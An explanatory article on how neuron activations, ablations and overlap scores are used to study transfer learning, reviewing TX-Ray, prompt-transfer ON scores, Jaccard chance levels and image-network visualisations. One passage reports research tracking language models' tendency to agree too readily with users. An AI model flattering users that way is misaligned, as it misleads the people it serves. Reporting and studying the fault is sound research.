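# Using neuron activations to explain what transfers between tasks in a neural network

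## Neurons, transfer and what an attribution claims

Transfer learning means training a neural network on one task (the source task) and then using it on another (the target task), usually after further training. A network that has learned to predict words in English prose will often learn to tell positive film reviews from negative ones faster and more accurately than a network that starts from random weights. Nobody fully understands why. One way to investigate is to look for the neurons responsible for the improvement.

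In *TX-Ray*, Rethmeier, Saxena and Augenstein (2019) used neuron activations to study transfer on a small scale. They trained a language model with 1,500 neurons to predict text from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, then ran it on film reviews from IMDB. They later trained it further to classify the reviews as positive or negative. Before this further training, neuron 1360 responded to words such as "no" in both collections, and to "but" in the reviews. Sensitivity to disagreement is plausibly useful for telling praise from complaint, and they wrote that the neuron had "transferred" well to the new domain. "Transferred" could mean several different things here, and they need different evidence.

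### What a neuron is

A neuron is one hidden unit of a network, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. The network in *TX-Ray* was an LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. Most later studies use transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP layer, also called the feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. In the notation of Su, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, slightly simplified, the MLP layer computes

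FFN(x) = max(xW₁ + b₁, 0)W₂ + b₂

Here x is the layer's input vector at one token position. Multiplying it by the weights W₁ and adding b₁ gives one number per neuron. The max replaces negative numbers with zero, and the results are the activations. Each neuron also has a fixed vector, which is one row of W₂. The layer multiplies each neuron's vector by its activation, adds up the results and adds b₂. So a neuron with activation 3 contributes three times its vector at that position, and one with activation 0 contributes nothing.

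Current models use a gated version of this layer, which multiplies two numbers for each neuron instead of taking a simple max. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) defines neurons as the values just before the final multiplication by W₂, as does most recent work. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines neurons in models that are small by present standards, yet each model has between 229,376 and 350,208 of them. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so some researchers prefer sparse autoencoder features. These are directions in activation space, learned by a separate small network, that are each meant to represent one concept.

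### Gains and losses from a source task

Pretraining is training on the source task, typically on a large amount of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning continues training on the target task and changes the weights again. Zero-shot use applies the pretrained network to the target task without changing its weights. The remark about neuron 1360 concerned zero-shot use, before any training on film reviews.

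The transfer gain is the performance on the target task with source training minus the performance without it, so it can be negative. Su and colleagues kept a language model's weights fixed and trained only a "soft prompt", a short series of learned vectors placed before the input. They compared starting this training from random vectors with starting from a prompt already trained on another task. For the model RoBERTa-large, starting from a trained prompt raised accuracy on laptop reviews from 76.4% to 79.1%, a transfer gain of 2.7 points. On a test of judgements about justice, it lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 78.2%, a transfer gain of −2.8 points.

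Measuring the gain from transfer requires a network that was never trained on the source task. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) compares four networks: one with random weights, one trained on the target task from random weights, one that is only pretrained, and one that is pretrained and then fine-tuned on the target task. The gain is the accuracy of the fine-tuned network minus the accuracy of the network trained from scratch. The other two networks show the starting point of each before it was trained on the target task.

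### Three claims in one word

Someone who points at a neuron and says that it transferred may be making any of these claims:

1. The neuron is active on both tasks.
2. Both tasks need the neuron.
3. Source training gave the neuron a function, and the transfer gain depends on that function.

Recording activations is enough to show that a neuron is active on both tasks. Rethmeier and colleagues did this for neuron 1360 by running both kinds of text through the network and comparing the activations. But a neuron can be active without affecting the network's output, because later layers may not use it or other neurons may cancel its contribution.

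Showing that both tasks need a neuron requires intervening on it. In ablation, researchers replace the neuron's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input, and measure how much the network's performance drops. If accuracy falls on both tasks, both depend on the neuron, at least under that kind of ablation and on those inputs. This doesn't show where the neuron's function came from, because a network that learned both tasks at the same time could give the same result.

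The claim about the gain is that pretraining improved performance on the target task and that this neuron mediates the improvement. Supporting it requires two interventions, one on the network's training history (a comparison with a network that had no source training) and one on the neuron (an ablation). It also requires some reason to think that the two effects are connected.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about research on the insides of language models in general in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, in which observations support claims about association, interventions support claims about the average effect of a change, and claims about what would have happened in a particular case need more than either. In a pilot study, they rated 186 claims from 50 papers and found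 that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They inferred the strength of a claim from its verbs, such as "encodes" or "mediates", so the figure partly measures loose wording. The same concern applies to "transferred", which can also imply more than the evidence supports.

The field's vocabulary makes it easier to mistake other results for evidence of transfer. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) pick the neurons that matter most for a "source" task, ablate them, and test the model on a "target" task. This doesn't measure transfer, because the model has already finished training and didn't learn one task before the other. "Selection task" and "test task" are clearer names.

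### How much overlap is a lot?

Many studies compare sets of neurons rather than single neurons. They first give each neuron an attribution, a score for how much it contributes to the network's output or performance on a task. Han and colleagues pair each problem with a slightly altered one that has a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron, they multiply the difference in activation between the two versions by the gradient, which is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes as the activation changes. The product estimates how much that preference would change if the neuron's activation were replaced with the one from the altered problem. The estimate is a linear approximation, but it scores all the neurons at once, whereas actually replacing the activations would need a separate run for each neuron. They then keep the top-scoring 0.1% of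 neurons for each task.

The usual way to compare two such sets is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no neurons in common. Two sets of 300 neurons that share 100 have an overlap of 100/500, or 20%.

Random sets overlap too, and it is easy to work out by how much. Take N neurons and draw two sets independently, each with a share p of the total. A given neuron lands in both with probability p × p, so the sets have about p²N neurons in common. Together they cover pN + pN − p²N. Dividing one by the other gives

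p²N / (2pN − p²N) = p / (2 − p)

*Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* (Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues, 2019) proves the general version, for sets of different sizes. An overlap score means little without the threshold used to select the neurons, because the chance level depends on that threshold. If researchers keep the top 0.1% of neurons, the chance level is 0.05%, so an overlap of 3% is sixty times chance. If they keep the top 5%, the chance level is about 2.6%, and the same overlap is barely above chance.

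Han and colleagues found that the important neurons for two tasks overlap by 12.9% on average when the tasks are from the same domain (two kinds of arithmetic, say) and by 3.0% when they are from different domains. Both figures are far above the 0.05% expected by chance if the important neurons could be anywhere in the network. But the important neurons for all four domains in the study cluster in the same middle and late layers. If every set fell within the same tenth of the network, random draws from that tenth would overlap by about 0.5%. The 3.0% overlap is still well above this, but it is about six times the chance level rather than sixty.

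In any case, the overlap between two tasks' neurons can easily exceed chance. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) counts the neurons that rank in the top 0.5% for all seven of its tasks. Seven random sets of that size would almost never share a neuron, yet the paper finds neurons common to all seven tasks and concludes that some models have neurons with a general role in every task. An overlap between two tasks may consist largely of these general neurons, in which case we learn little from it about any skill the two tasks share.

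The neurons identified also depend on the attribution method. Li and Subramani ran two methods on the same tasks in the same models, and the two sets of neurons for a single task overlapped by only 16% on average. High overlap between two tasks shows that a method picked many of the same neurons for both, but ablation is needed to test whether either task depends on them.

### What to put in a neuron's place

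Ablating a neuron replaces its activation with a value the experimenter chooses, so the rest of the network still receives a number from it. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a set of inputs. Resample ablation uses the activation from another, random input. A more careful variant, counterfactual ablation, uses the activation from an input that differs from the original only in the respect under study. For example, the neuron's activation on "a dull film" is replaced with its activation on "a great film". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally recommend matched inputs, because zeroing a neuron can do damage for many reasons, while a matched swap changes only what differs between the two texts.

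Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why the choice of replacement value matters so much. A replacement deletes information that the network was using, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also mislead the later layers, either by making them treat the input as a different one or by giving them a combination that never occurred in training. To separate the two effects, Li and Janson searched for the constant value that does the least harm. When GPT-2, a small language model, had to complete sentences with the right name, the loss from this best constant for the median component (an attention head or a whole MLP layer, not a single neuron) was 33% of the loss from mean ablation. It was only 11% of the loss from zero ablation, so most of the apparent importance under zero ablation came from the misleading replacement.

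### A worked example

Suppose a network pretrained on encyclopedia text and fine-tuned on film reviews judges 80% of new reviews correctly. A network of the same design trained only on the film reviews gets 70%, so the transfer gain is 10 points. A researcher picks a few hundred neurons that seem likely to carry the gain and ablates them, and accuracy falls to 72%. Ablating the same number of random neurons lowers accuracy only to 79%.

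The random control is needed because removing any part of a network tends to hurt its performance. If removing the random neurons had also lowered accuracy to 73%, the chosen neurons would matter little more than others. Li and Subramani draw their control from outside the chosen set, match it in size and component type, and report the difference as a share of the intact network's accuracy. Here that is (79 − 72)/80, or just under 9%.

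The network without source training is needed to show that there is a gain to explain. If it had also reached 80%, the ablation results would still be 72% against 79%. A researcher who looked only at those results might claim that the knowledge from the encyclopedia is stored in these neurons, even though training on the encyclopedia had not improved accuracy.

Even with both controls in place, the results don't show that the chosen neurons account for 7 of the 10 points gained from pretraining. Out of 1,000 test reviews, the pretrained network would get 800 right, the network trained from scratch 700, and the ablated network 720. The 80 reviews lost through ablation could all be ones that the network trained from scratch also gets right, in which case the chosen neurons would be doing something that any network learns from film reviews alone. One can check this by comparing the networks'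 mistakes review by review. Neyshabur and colleagues made that kind of comparison between image networks with and without pretraining, though they didn't ablate anything. Another check is to pick the most important neurons of the network trained from scratch, by the same procedure, and ablate those. If that network also loses 7 points more than it loses from a random ablation, then the drop is what one gets from removing any network's most important neurons.

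Zero ablation can also make neurons look informative when they are not. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small language model ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected 12 neurons. Setting them to zero shrank the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the selected neurons shrank the margin by 24%. The neurons had passed the usual tests, but when Yavuz replaced their activations with values from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. Their activations were almost the same for every question, so zeroing them had removed a constant that the model relied on, and there was no sign that they carried information about any particular capital. In the film example, the corresponding test is to swap in activations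 from other reviews. If accuracy stays near 80%, the neurons do not help the network tell one review from another, although the gain might still depend on their constant level.

Ablation can also underestimate a part's contribution, because networks often have several parts that can do the same job. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that are normally idle and take over when others fail, and cite a case in which later parts of the network made up for about 70% of what the ablation had removed. If ablating the chosen neurons in the example had lowered the score by only 2 points, that would not have shown that the gain came from elsewhere.

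Ablating neurons after fine-tuning does not show when they acquired their function, because fine-tuning, rather than pretraining, may have created the useful behaviour. A more direct experiment would reset the chosen neurons to untrained weights after pretraining, fine-tune as before, and measure how much of the 10-point gain remains, with an equal number of random neurons reset for comparison. Even then, fine-tuning could rebuild what the reset had erased. A lost gain would not necessarily mean lost knowledge either, since pretraining also makes weights larger, and *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (2026) shows that weight scale alone is an important confounder in transfer experiments.

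## Comparing what neurons respond to before and after training

The most direct way to look for transfer in single neurons is to list what each neuron responds to before and after training the network on the target task. A neuron whose list stays the same may have carried something over from the source task, while one whose list changes probably has a different function after training. Rethmeier and colleagues built *TX-Ray* to make this comparison for networks that process text.

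### How TX-Ray describes a neuron

The researchers first run text through the network one token at a time. At each token, they keep only the most active neuron and its activation. In a network of 1,500 neurons, they discard the other 1,499 activations.

They then gather the records for each neuron. Suppose a neuron came first on "no" with an average activation of 0.6 and on "but" with an average of 0.2. Dividing each average by their sum gives 0.75 for "no" and 0.25 for "but". These add up to 1 and so form a probability distribution, but they don't measure how often the neuron responds to each word. If the average activations are the same, a word on which the neuron came first once gets the same probability as a word on which it came first ten thousand times.

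To measure how much a neuron has changed, they compare its distribution before training, p, with its distribution after training, q, using the Hellinger distance:

H(p, q) = √( ½ Σ (√pₖ − √qₖ)² )

The sum runs over every token k that appears in either distribution. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no tokens in common. For example, a neuron might have 0.5 on "no" and 0.5 on "but" before training, and 0.8 on "no" and 0.2 on "film" afterwards. Then "no" adds (√0.5 − √0.8)², or about 0.035, "but" adds 0.5 because it has disappeared, and "film" adds 0.2 because it is new. Half of the total is about 0.368, so the distance is the square root of that, about 0.61.

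The distance would be the same if "however" had appeared in place of "film", because the formula treats any two different words as equally unlike. The distance would be 0 if every activation of the neuron had halved, because dividing by the sum removes the overall level.

Finally, they label a neuron "shared" if it was the most active neuron on at least one token both before and after training, "avoided" if this was true only before, and "gained" if it was true only after. The Hellinger distance is undefined for an empty distribution, so they compute it only for shared neurons.

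### From Wikipedia to film reviews

Rethmeier and colleagues first tested the method on pretraining. They trained a one-layer LSTM on WikiText-2 for 50 epochs and compared its neurons at different points. Between the first and 48th epochs, 544 neurons counted as shared. That number rose to 1,335 between the 48th and 49th epochs, and the average distance was 99.92% smaller than in the first comparison. A small change is the expected result at that stage, because the network had almost stopped learning.

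In the zero-shot run on film reviews, 1,323 of the 1,500 neurons counted as shared between the two kinds of text. The researchers then added a classifier and fine-tuned the network until it reached an F1 score of about 80% on new reviews. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found. Only 675 neurons kept a non-empty distribution through fine-tuning, and 85 gained one. Some of the 85 look useful for judging reviews. Neuron 200 was the most active neuron for "great", "superb" and 139 other words. Neuron 372 was the most active only for "walter", and the researchers suggest it detects reviews of the television series *Breaking Bad*.

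They interpret these counts as broad transfer before fine-tuning and much less afterwards. But being "shared" is weak evidence of transfer, because a neuron would qualify even if it was the most active neuron for "with" in Wikipedia and for "dorothy" in the reviews. Neuron 637 is one of the 1,323 shared neurons, yet they present it as an example of poor transfer because its preferred words hardly match.

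A low distance doesn't reliably indicate transfer either. Neuron 877 had a low distance between its distributions before and after fine-tuning, but the words it responded to shifted from ones associated with war, such as "army", towards ones typical of film reviews. Rethmeier and colleagues concluded that little had transferred. They also warned against comparing the distances of neurons that have short word lists with those that have long ones, since short lists tend to produce larger distances.

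### The neuron in second place

Keeping only the most active neuron for each token causes a more serious problem. A neuron that is second most active on every token in the corpus never gets a record, so it counts as unused. A neuron with strongly negative activations also counts as unused, even though LSTM activations lie between −1 and 1 and a later layer can use −0.9 as much as 0.9.

A neuron can also become "avoided" even if its own activations don't change. Suppose that on the word "dull" neuron A has an activation of 0.6, B has 0.5 and C has 0.2. If fine-tuning raises C to 0.9 and leaves the other two alone, C replaces A as the neuron recorded for "dull". If the same thing happens on all of A's other words, its distribution will be empty. This may well have happened on a large scale, because after fine-tuning 20 neurons accounted for 83% of all the recorded activation. The fall from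 1,323 shared neurons to 675 may therefore reflect stronger activation in a few neurons as well as changes in the many that dropped out.

Coming first has no special importance for the classifier, which bases its decision on all 1,500 activations in the network's state at the end of a review.

### Removing the neurons that changed

Besides describing neurons, Rethmeier and colleagues removed four groups of them from the fine-tuned network. They report the change in F1 as a percentage of the intact network's score, so a 3.87% fall from a score of 80 would be about 3 points.

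| Neurons removed | Share of recorded activation | Change in training F1 | Change in test F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 740 avoided | none | +3.65% | +2.80% |
| 20 least active with any record | 0.004% | −3.79% | 0 |
| 20 most active | 83.12% | −4.99% | −1.43% |
| 85 gained | 3.01% | −3.71% | −3.87% |

The 740 avoided neurons are all those with an empty distribution after fine-tuning, including any whose distribution was already empty before it. Removing them raised the score, so they were not idle and must, on balance, have been making the classifier worse. The researchers compare this rise to "lottery ticket" pruning, in which a network stays accurate after losing most of its weights. That comparison suggests another explanation for the rise, that removing almost any half of this network might have helped.

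Activation poorly predicts a neuron's importance. The 20 most active neurons produced 83% of the recorded activation, but removing them lowered performance on new reviews by only 1.43%. Removing the 85 gained neurons lowered it by more than twice as much. Rethmeier and colleagues suggest that other neurons duplicate the information in the older neurons but not in the gained ones.

None of the four tests included removing random neurons as a control, so it is hard to say whether 3.87% is a lot for 85 neurons. Removing three very different groups, one with 83% of the activation and one with 0.004%, lowered training F1 by 3.7% to 5% each time, which gives some reason to doubt it. Removing random groups of 20 and 85 neurons would show whether nearly any removal lowers F1 this much.

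Even with that control, the tests would provide little evidence about what the network took from Wikipedia, because the gained neurons appear to have got their role from training on reviews. The researchers also didn't train a network on the reviews alone, so we don't know whether transfer helped, or by how much.

### The same method applied to translation

Saxena, one of TX-Ray's three designers, got the opposite result from pruning in a 2020 master's thesis called *Understanding and Analyzing Model Robustness and Knowledge-Transfer in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*. The network's encoder, which reads the English sentence, had 512 neurons. The network first learned to reproduce English sentences, then to translate them into German, French and Spanish in turn, with 40,000 sentence pairs for each language.

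Before each new language, Saxena removed the "dead" neurons, those that had never been the most active on any token. The table gives BLEU-4 scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Language | No pretraining | Sequential training | Sequential training, dead neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.201 | 0.213 | 0.054 |
| French | 0.232 | 0.206 | 0.064 |
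| Spanish | 0.226 | 0.231 | 0.087 |

Saxena argues that translation suffers because it requires choosing among thousands of words, whereas the film-review network chose between only two answers. A simpler possibility is that many of the dead neurons were useful even though they were never the most active neuron for any token. When Saxena instead removed the 51 neurons with the lowest total activation over all tokens, the scores fell only to 0.199, 0.173 and 0.143.

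Comparing the pretrained networks with the thesis's networks without pretraining gives transfer gains of 0.012 for German, −0.026 for French and 0.005 for Spanish. The comparison is slightly uneven because the networks without pretraining used separate vocabularies. Removing the dead neurons lowered the German translator's score by 0.160, more than ten times its gain from pretraining. Most of that loss must be ability that a network without pretraining would also have had. Saxena describes the encoder as frozen at each step, which would have left the network little chance to recover.

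Saxena also replaced the Hellinger distance with the change in a neuron's summed activation, but the resulting ranking is hard to trust. The thesis presents neuron 65 as the least changed in the step from English to German, although its total went from −3,465 to 3,854 and all five of its top words were new. In each of the three language steps, the total changed more for the neuron labelled least changed than for the one labelled most changed. Also, if the encoder really was frozen, its neurons should have responded to the same English sentences as before.

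### Watching image networks change

For images, researchers often generate a picture that strongly activates each neuron, since there is no list of words to record. They start from noise, compute how each pixel affects the neuron's activation, and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise it. In these networks, many units apply the same filter at different places in the image. Together they form a channel, which studies usually treat as one neuron.

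In *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020), Szabó, Katona and colleagues made about 30,000 such pictures of the image classifier InceptionV1. They started from a version pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned it on several smaller collections. The main one was CelebA, which has more than 200,000 photographs of faces.

The researchers found that fine-tuning replaced the features some channels detected and reused those of others. Facial features appeared in the pictures after the network had trained on only 100 to 600 faces. The higher layers had rarely shown anything similar before, so the researchers concluded that fine-tuning had created these detectors, not merely uncovered them. Other face detectors seemed to develop from detectors of animal faces, which are common in ImageNet and appear there at about the right size. The lower layers mostly kept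 their patterns and changed only the colours they responded to.

A detector that formed during fine-tuning can't itself have come from ImageNet, but the lower-layer patterns that feed into it may have. The speed of learning is some evidence that they did. Testing this would require measuring how quickly the same detectors form in a network that starts from random weights. Neyshabur and colleagues made this comparison, but they measured accuracy instead of detector formation.

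After fine-tuning on smaller collections of flowers and pets, many channels in the higher layers instead ended up with pictures that the researchers couldn't tell apart. If those channels do the same job, ablating them one at a time would understate their importance.

Szabó and colleagues acknowledge that highlighting examples can easily become cherry-picking, and that people tend to make up stories about ambiguous images. Each picture also shows only one thing that a neuron responds to, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several. When they used a face generator to make the pictures more realistic, some features that appeared in run after run, such as the person's gender, turned out to be artifacts of the procedure.

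*A Visual Analytics Framework for Explaining and Diagnosing Transfer Learning Processes* (Ma, Fan and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that both visualizes neurons and scores them by Layer Conductance, an attribution method that estimates how much each neuron contributes to the network's prediction. Each neuron gets one score per target image, and the tool matches neurons in the source and fine-tuned networks whose scores are similar across those images. Unlike TX-Ray, it can therefore detect when a neuron's role has moved to a different neuron.

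One case study used AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained on product photographs from Amazon and then fine-tuned on webcam photographs of the same kinds of objects. For bicycles, the five most important neurons in layer 7 were the same before and after fine-tuning, though many of the connections leading into that layer had changed. Another case study used a network trained on photographed house numbers and then fine-tuned on handwritten digits. For the digit 8, neuron 37, which responds to long free curves, rose from 16th to fifth in importance. Neuron 245 in the fine-tuned network most closely resembled neuron 54 in the original.

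The tool also tests whether a neuron responds similarly to the two collections. A linear classifier predicts which collection an image came from using the neurons' scores, and neurons with little weight in the classifier count as shared. For bicycles, neuron 173 in layer 5, which seems to respond to handlebars and frames, counted as shared, while neurons for flat ellipses, perhaps tyres seen at an angle, did not. But a neuron can have little weight without being shared, because if two neurons carry the same information about the collection, the classifier may rely on one and give the other almost no weight.

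Ma and colleagues define a "transferability score" as the fine-tuned network's accuracy on the target images minus the source network's. This score doesn't measure the transfer gain, because the source network got only about 40% of the webcam photographs right and almost any training on them would have produced a high score. A network trained on those photographs alone might have done just as well as the fine-tuned one. Two machine learning practitioners tried the tool and found it useful, but this tests its design more than its explanations.

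### Fine-tuned language models

Current language models have too many neurons to inspect one by one, so recent studies use a few numbers to summarise the change. How much change they find depends heavily on what they measure.

*Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) compares general models with versions fine-tuned for medicine. The researchers ran 100 million tokens of medical articles through each model and recorded which neurons were active, meaning their gate value was above zero. The activation patterns before and after fine-tuning were similar in every layer, and the researchers concluded that the pretrained neurons remain largely reusable.

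Their measure, edit distance, can understate the change. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. The strings 0101010101 and 1010101010 differ in all ten positions, but their edit distance is only 2, because deleting the first 0 and adding a 0 at the end turns the first string into the second. Neurons have fixed positions, so counting the positions that differ would be more informative.

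A small change in these patterns can also accompany a large change in performance. Tanwar and colleagues subtracted what they call tuning vectors, which capture how fine-tuning changed the weights. Average accuracy on medical classification and multiple-choice questions fell from 72% to 25% for the Llama model, but only from 80% to 74% for Qwen. The Llama model's accuracy dropped to 9% on one multiple-choice test, well below chance, so it probably lost much of its accuracy by failing to answer in the expected format.

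*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that a model's activation vectors still had similarities of 0.97 or more to the originals after fine-tuning on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. It also found that fine-tuning had disrupted some sparse autoencoder features, which it sorted into categories such as conversational style, code and reasoning. Both findings can be true because a few large values can dominate a similarity score. For example, the vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, although their second and third coordinates are swapped.

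Researchers can also compare neurons' weights without running any text through the model. *Flash Interpretability* (2025) translates each neuron's weights into the word they most strongly suggest. For 75.4% of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, that word was the same in the pretrained model and the version tuned to follow instructions. One of these neurons translated to "dog", and forcing it to a very high value made the tuned model name dogs whenever the researchers asked for its favourite animal. The neuron can therefore still influence the tuned model, at least when its value is set artificially high.

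### From activity to contribution

A neuron's contribution to the layer's output depends on its fixed vector as well as its activation. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 3 and a vector of length 0.1, while neuron B has an activation of 1 and a vector of length 2 in the same direction. A is three times as active, but it adds 0.3 to the output and B adds 2. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, measure a neuron's share of the layer's output as

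share = (u · m) / ‖m‖²

where u is the neuron's activation times its vector and m is the sum of these products over all neurons in the layer. The shares of all the neurons add up to 1, and a neuron that works against the rest has a negative share. Here A's share is 13% and B's is 87%.

Wang and colleagues used both activations and shares to track two faults in language models, getting stuck in repetition and agreeing too readily with the user. For each fault, they found a few directions that separate faulty answers from good ones. Training on example answers tended to shift these directions. Training with rewards mostly left them in place and changed how often the model's internal states fell along them, or how strongly those states affected the answer. A fault can therefore become rarer even if the neurons behind it change little.

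*H-Neurons* (2025) uses a similar measure of contribution to study when neurons become linked to hallucination, or confident false answers. The researchers trained a simple classifier to spot false answers in instruction-tuned models, and it relied on fewer than 0.1% of the neurons. When they applied it unchanged to the original pretrained models, it did better than guessing for all six models on all three sets of questions. In most of the models, the weights of the neurons it relied on had also changed less than average during tuning.

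Keeping the classifier fixed makes this stronger evidence of continuity than a count of shared neurons. It shows that the neurons already signalled false answers before instruction tuning, but not that they caused those answers in the pretrained models. A classifier built on other neurons might have carried over equally well.

*CRANE* (2026) comes closer to testing function. The researchers picked neurons that mattered for one language in a pretrained model, then disabled the same neurons in its chat version. The chat model got worse at that language, most clearly for Vietnamese, so some of the neurons had kept their role through the later training. The researchers describe this as partial preservation of the neurons' influence and don't conclude that each neuron stayed the same. Disabling neurons chosen by their activations alone had small and inconsistent effects.

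### Whether the changed neurons matter

Several of these methods highlight the neurons whose activations changed most, but those neurons may have little effect. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model on questions about reactor safety by training a small set of added weights, which raised its BLEU score from 0.027 to 0.150. They then silenced neurons whose activations had changed strongly. Silencing neuron 890 left the score at 0.150, silencing neuron 560 raised it to 0.152, and silencing six such neurons together had the largest effect. The six may compensate for one another, or only some of them may matter, and the size of their activation changes does not show which.

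When researchers study transfer, looking for large changes may even lead them to the wrong neurons. If pretraining gives a neuron a function that the target task can use as it is, fine-tuning tends to change the neuron very little. The neuron will show a small Hellinger distance and stable weights, and it will contribute to the transfer gain through a new classifier that uses it. But a neuron that is irrelevant to the target task will often look the same, because fine-tuning tends to change it very little too. To tell the two apart, researchers have to compare the neurons with a measured transfer gain or intervene on them.

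## Neuron overlap as a predictor of measured transfer

If shared neurons help one task benefit from another, tasks that share more neurons should transfer better. Testing this requires many pairs of tasks, an overlap score for each pair, and a separate measurement of how much training on one task helps performance on the other.

This test has unusually few confounds because Su and colleagues train only the soft prompt, 100 vectors placed before the input, and keep the model's weights frozen. Each neuron therefore computes the same function for every task, and its activations can differ only because the prompt or the text differs.

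Frozen weights also limit what can transfer, because training on the source task can only find vectors that use functions the model's neurons already had.

### The ON score

Su and colleagues trained prompts for 17 tasks of six types: sentiment analysis, natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), ethical judgement, paraphrase detection, question answering and summarisation. Their two main models were RoBERTa-large (330 million parameters) and T5-XXL (11 billion). RoBERTa can only fill in a single word, so they used it only for the 13 tasks that don't require longer answers.

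They then used each prompt, unchanged, on every other task. This zero-shot transfer generally worked between tasks of the same type, but most prompts did about as well as random vectors on tasks of a different type. One possible reason is that the tasks use different answer words, such as "positive" for sentiment and "yes" for inference. The researchers checked this in the smaller RoBERTa-base by using numbers as the answers for every task, but transfer between types remained poor.

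To compare two prompts, they ran each one through the model with no input sentence. They recorded the activations in the top three layers at the position where the model produces its answer, and set every positive activation to 1 and the rest to 0. The overlapping rate of activated neurons, or ON, is the cosine similarity of the two resulting lists. For lists of ones and zeros, this is

ON = (neurons active in both) / √(neurons active in the first × neurons active in the second)

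If one prompt activates 200 neurons, the other activates 150, and 90 are active in both, the ON score is 90/√30,000, or 0.52. The Jaccard overlap of the same sets is 90/260, or 0.35. The two measures also have different chance levels. Two random sets that each contain a share p of the neurons have an expected ON score of about p, so a score of 0.5 is about what chance would give if each prompt activates half the neurons. The ON score also ignores activation strength, so a neuron with an activation of 0.01 counts as much as one with an activation of 10.

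### How well ON predicts zero-shot transfer

For each target task, Su and colleagues ranked the source prompts by ON and again by zero-shot performance. They computed Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They did the same for four measures that compare the prompts' vectors directly, without using neurons. The table gives the average correlations for ON and for the best of those four measures, the average cosine similarity between vectors.

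| Model | ON | Vector similarity |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 0.648 | 0.517 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.497 | 0.447 |
| T5-small | 0.525 | 0.371 |
| T5-base | 0.491 | 0.424 |
| T5-XXL | 0.369 | 0.335 |

ON did better in every model, but its lead in the two main models was small and depended on the choice of layers. With all layers instead of the top three, ON's correlation was 0.456 in RoBERTa-large, about the same as vector similarity's, and 0.320 in T5-XXL, slightly below vector similarity's.

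ON's lead over vector similarity also depends on the mix of tasks. Six of RoBERTa's 13 tasks are sentiment tasks, and on these ON's correlation in RoBERTa-large is 0.709, compared with 0.382 for vector similarity. Averaged over the other seven tasks, vector similarity has the higher correlation, at 0.50 compared with 0.32 for ON. Vector similarity is also higher in T5-XXL over the 11 tasks that aren't about sentiment, at 0.39 compared with 0.34.

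A more serious problem is that neuron overlap (ON) and transfer both depend on the type of task. In RoBERTa-large, ON averages 0.282 for two tasks of the same type and 0.214 for two of different types, and transfer mostly works within a type. Any measure that distinguishes sentiment tasks from inference tasks will therefore correlate with transfer, even if the overlapping neurons play no part in it. Su and colleagues didn't compare ON with the simplest such measure, which would score 1 for two tasks of the same type and 0 otherwise. Testing whether ON can rank source tasks of the same type as the target would be more informative.

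Answer words may also raise the score. ON uses neurons near the end of the network, at the position of the answer, so two sentiment prompts may share neurons that promote the word "positive". The experiment with numbers as answers tested whether answer words explain the poor transfer, not whether they explain the overlap.

Converting prompts from one model for use in another gives ON some further support. The researchers trained a small network on the inference task MNLI to turn RoBERTa-large prompts into T5-XXL prompts. The converted prompts reached 82.7% and 88.2% on the two other inference tasks but did no better than random vectors on sentiment. ON between the converted prompts and prompts trained directly on T5-XXL was 0.567 for the other inference tasks and 0.534 for tasks of other types. The difference is in the right direction but tiny compared with the difference in accuracy. Vector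 similarity was lower for the other inference tasks (0.027) than for tasks of other types (0.041), which is the wrong order.

### Why ON does worse in larger models

ON's correlation with transfer falls as the models grow, from 0.525 in T5-small to 0.369 in T5-XXL. Su and colleagues suspect that redundant neurons explain the drop. For example, if neurons A and B both detect praise, a prompt for film reviews might activate A while a prompt for laptop reviews activates B. The two prompts could transfer well even though these neurons add nothing to their overlap. If larger models have more such duplicates, overlap will reflect less of what the tasks have in common.

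Neuron overlap (ON) can be low even between prompts for the same task. In RoBERTa-large, pairs of prompts trained on the same task from different random seeds had an average ON of only 0.394.

To fix this, the researchers trained three prompts for each task from different seeds and counted a neuron as active only if all three prompts activated it. This excludes neurons A and B if some film-review prompts activate only A and others only B. On T5-XXL, the correlation rose from 0.369 to 0.463.

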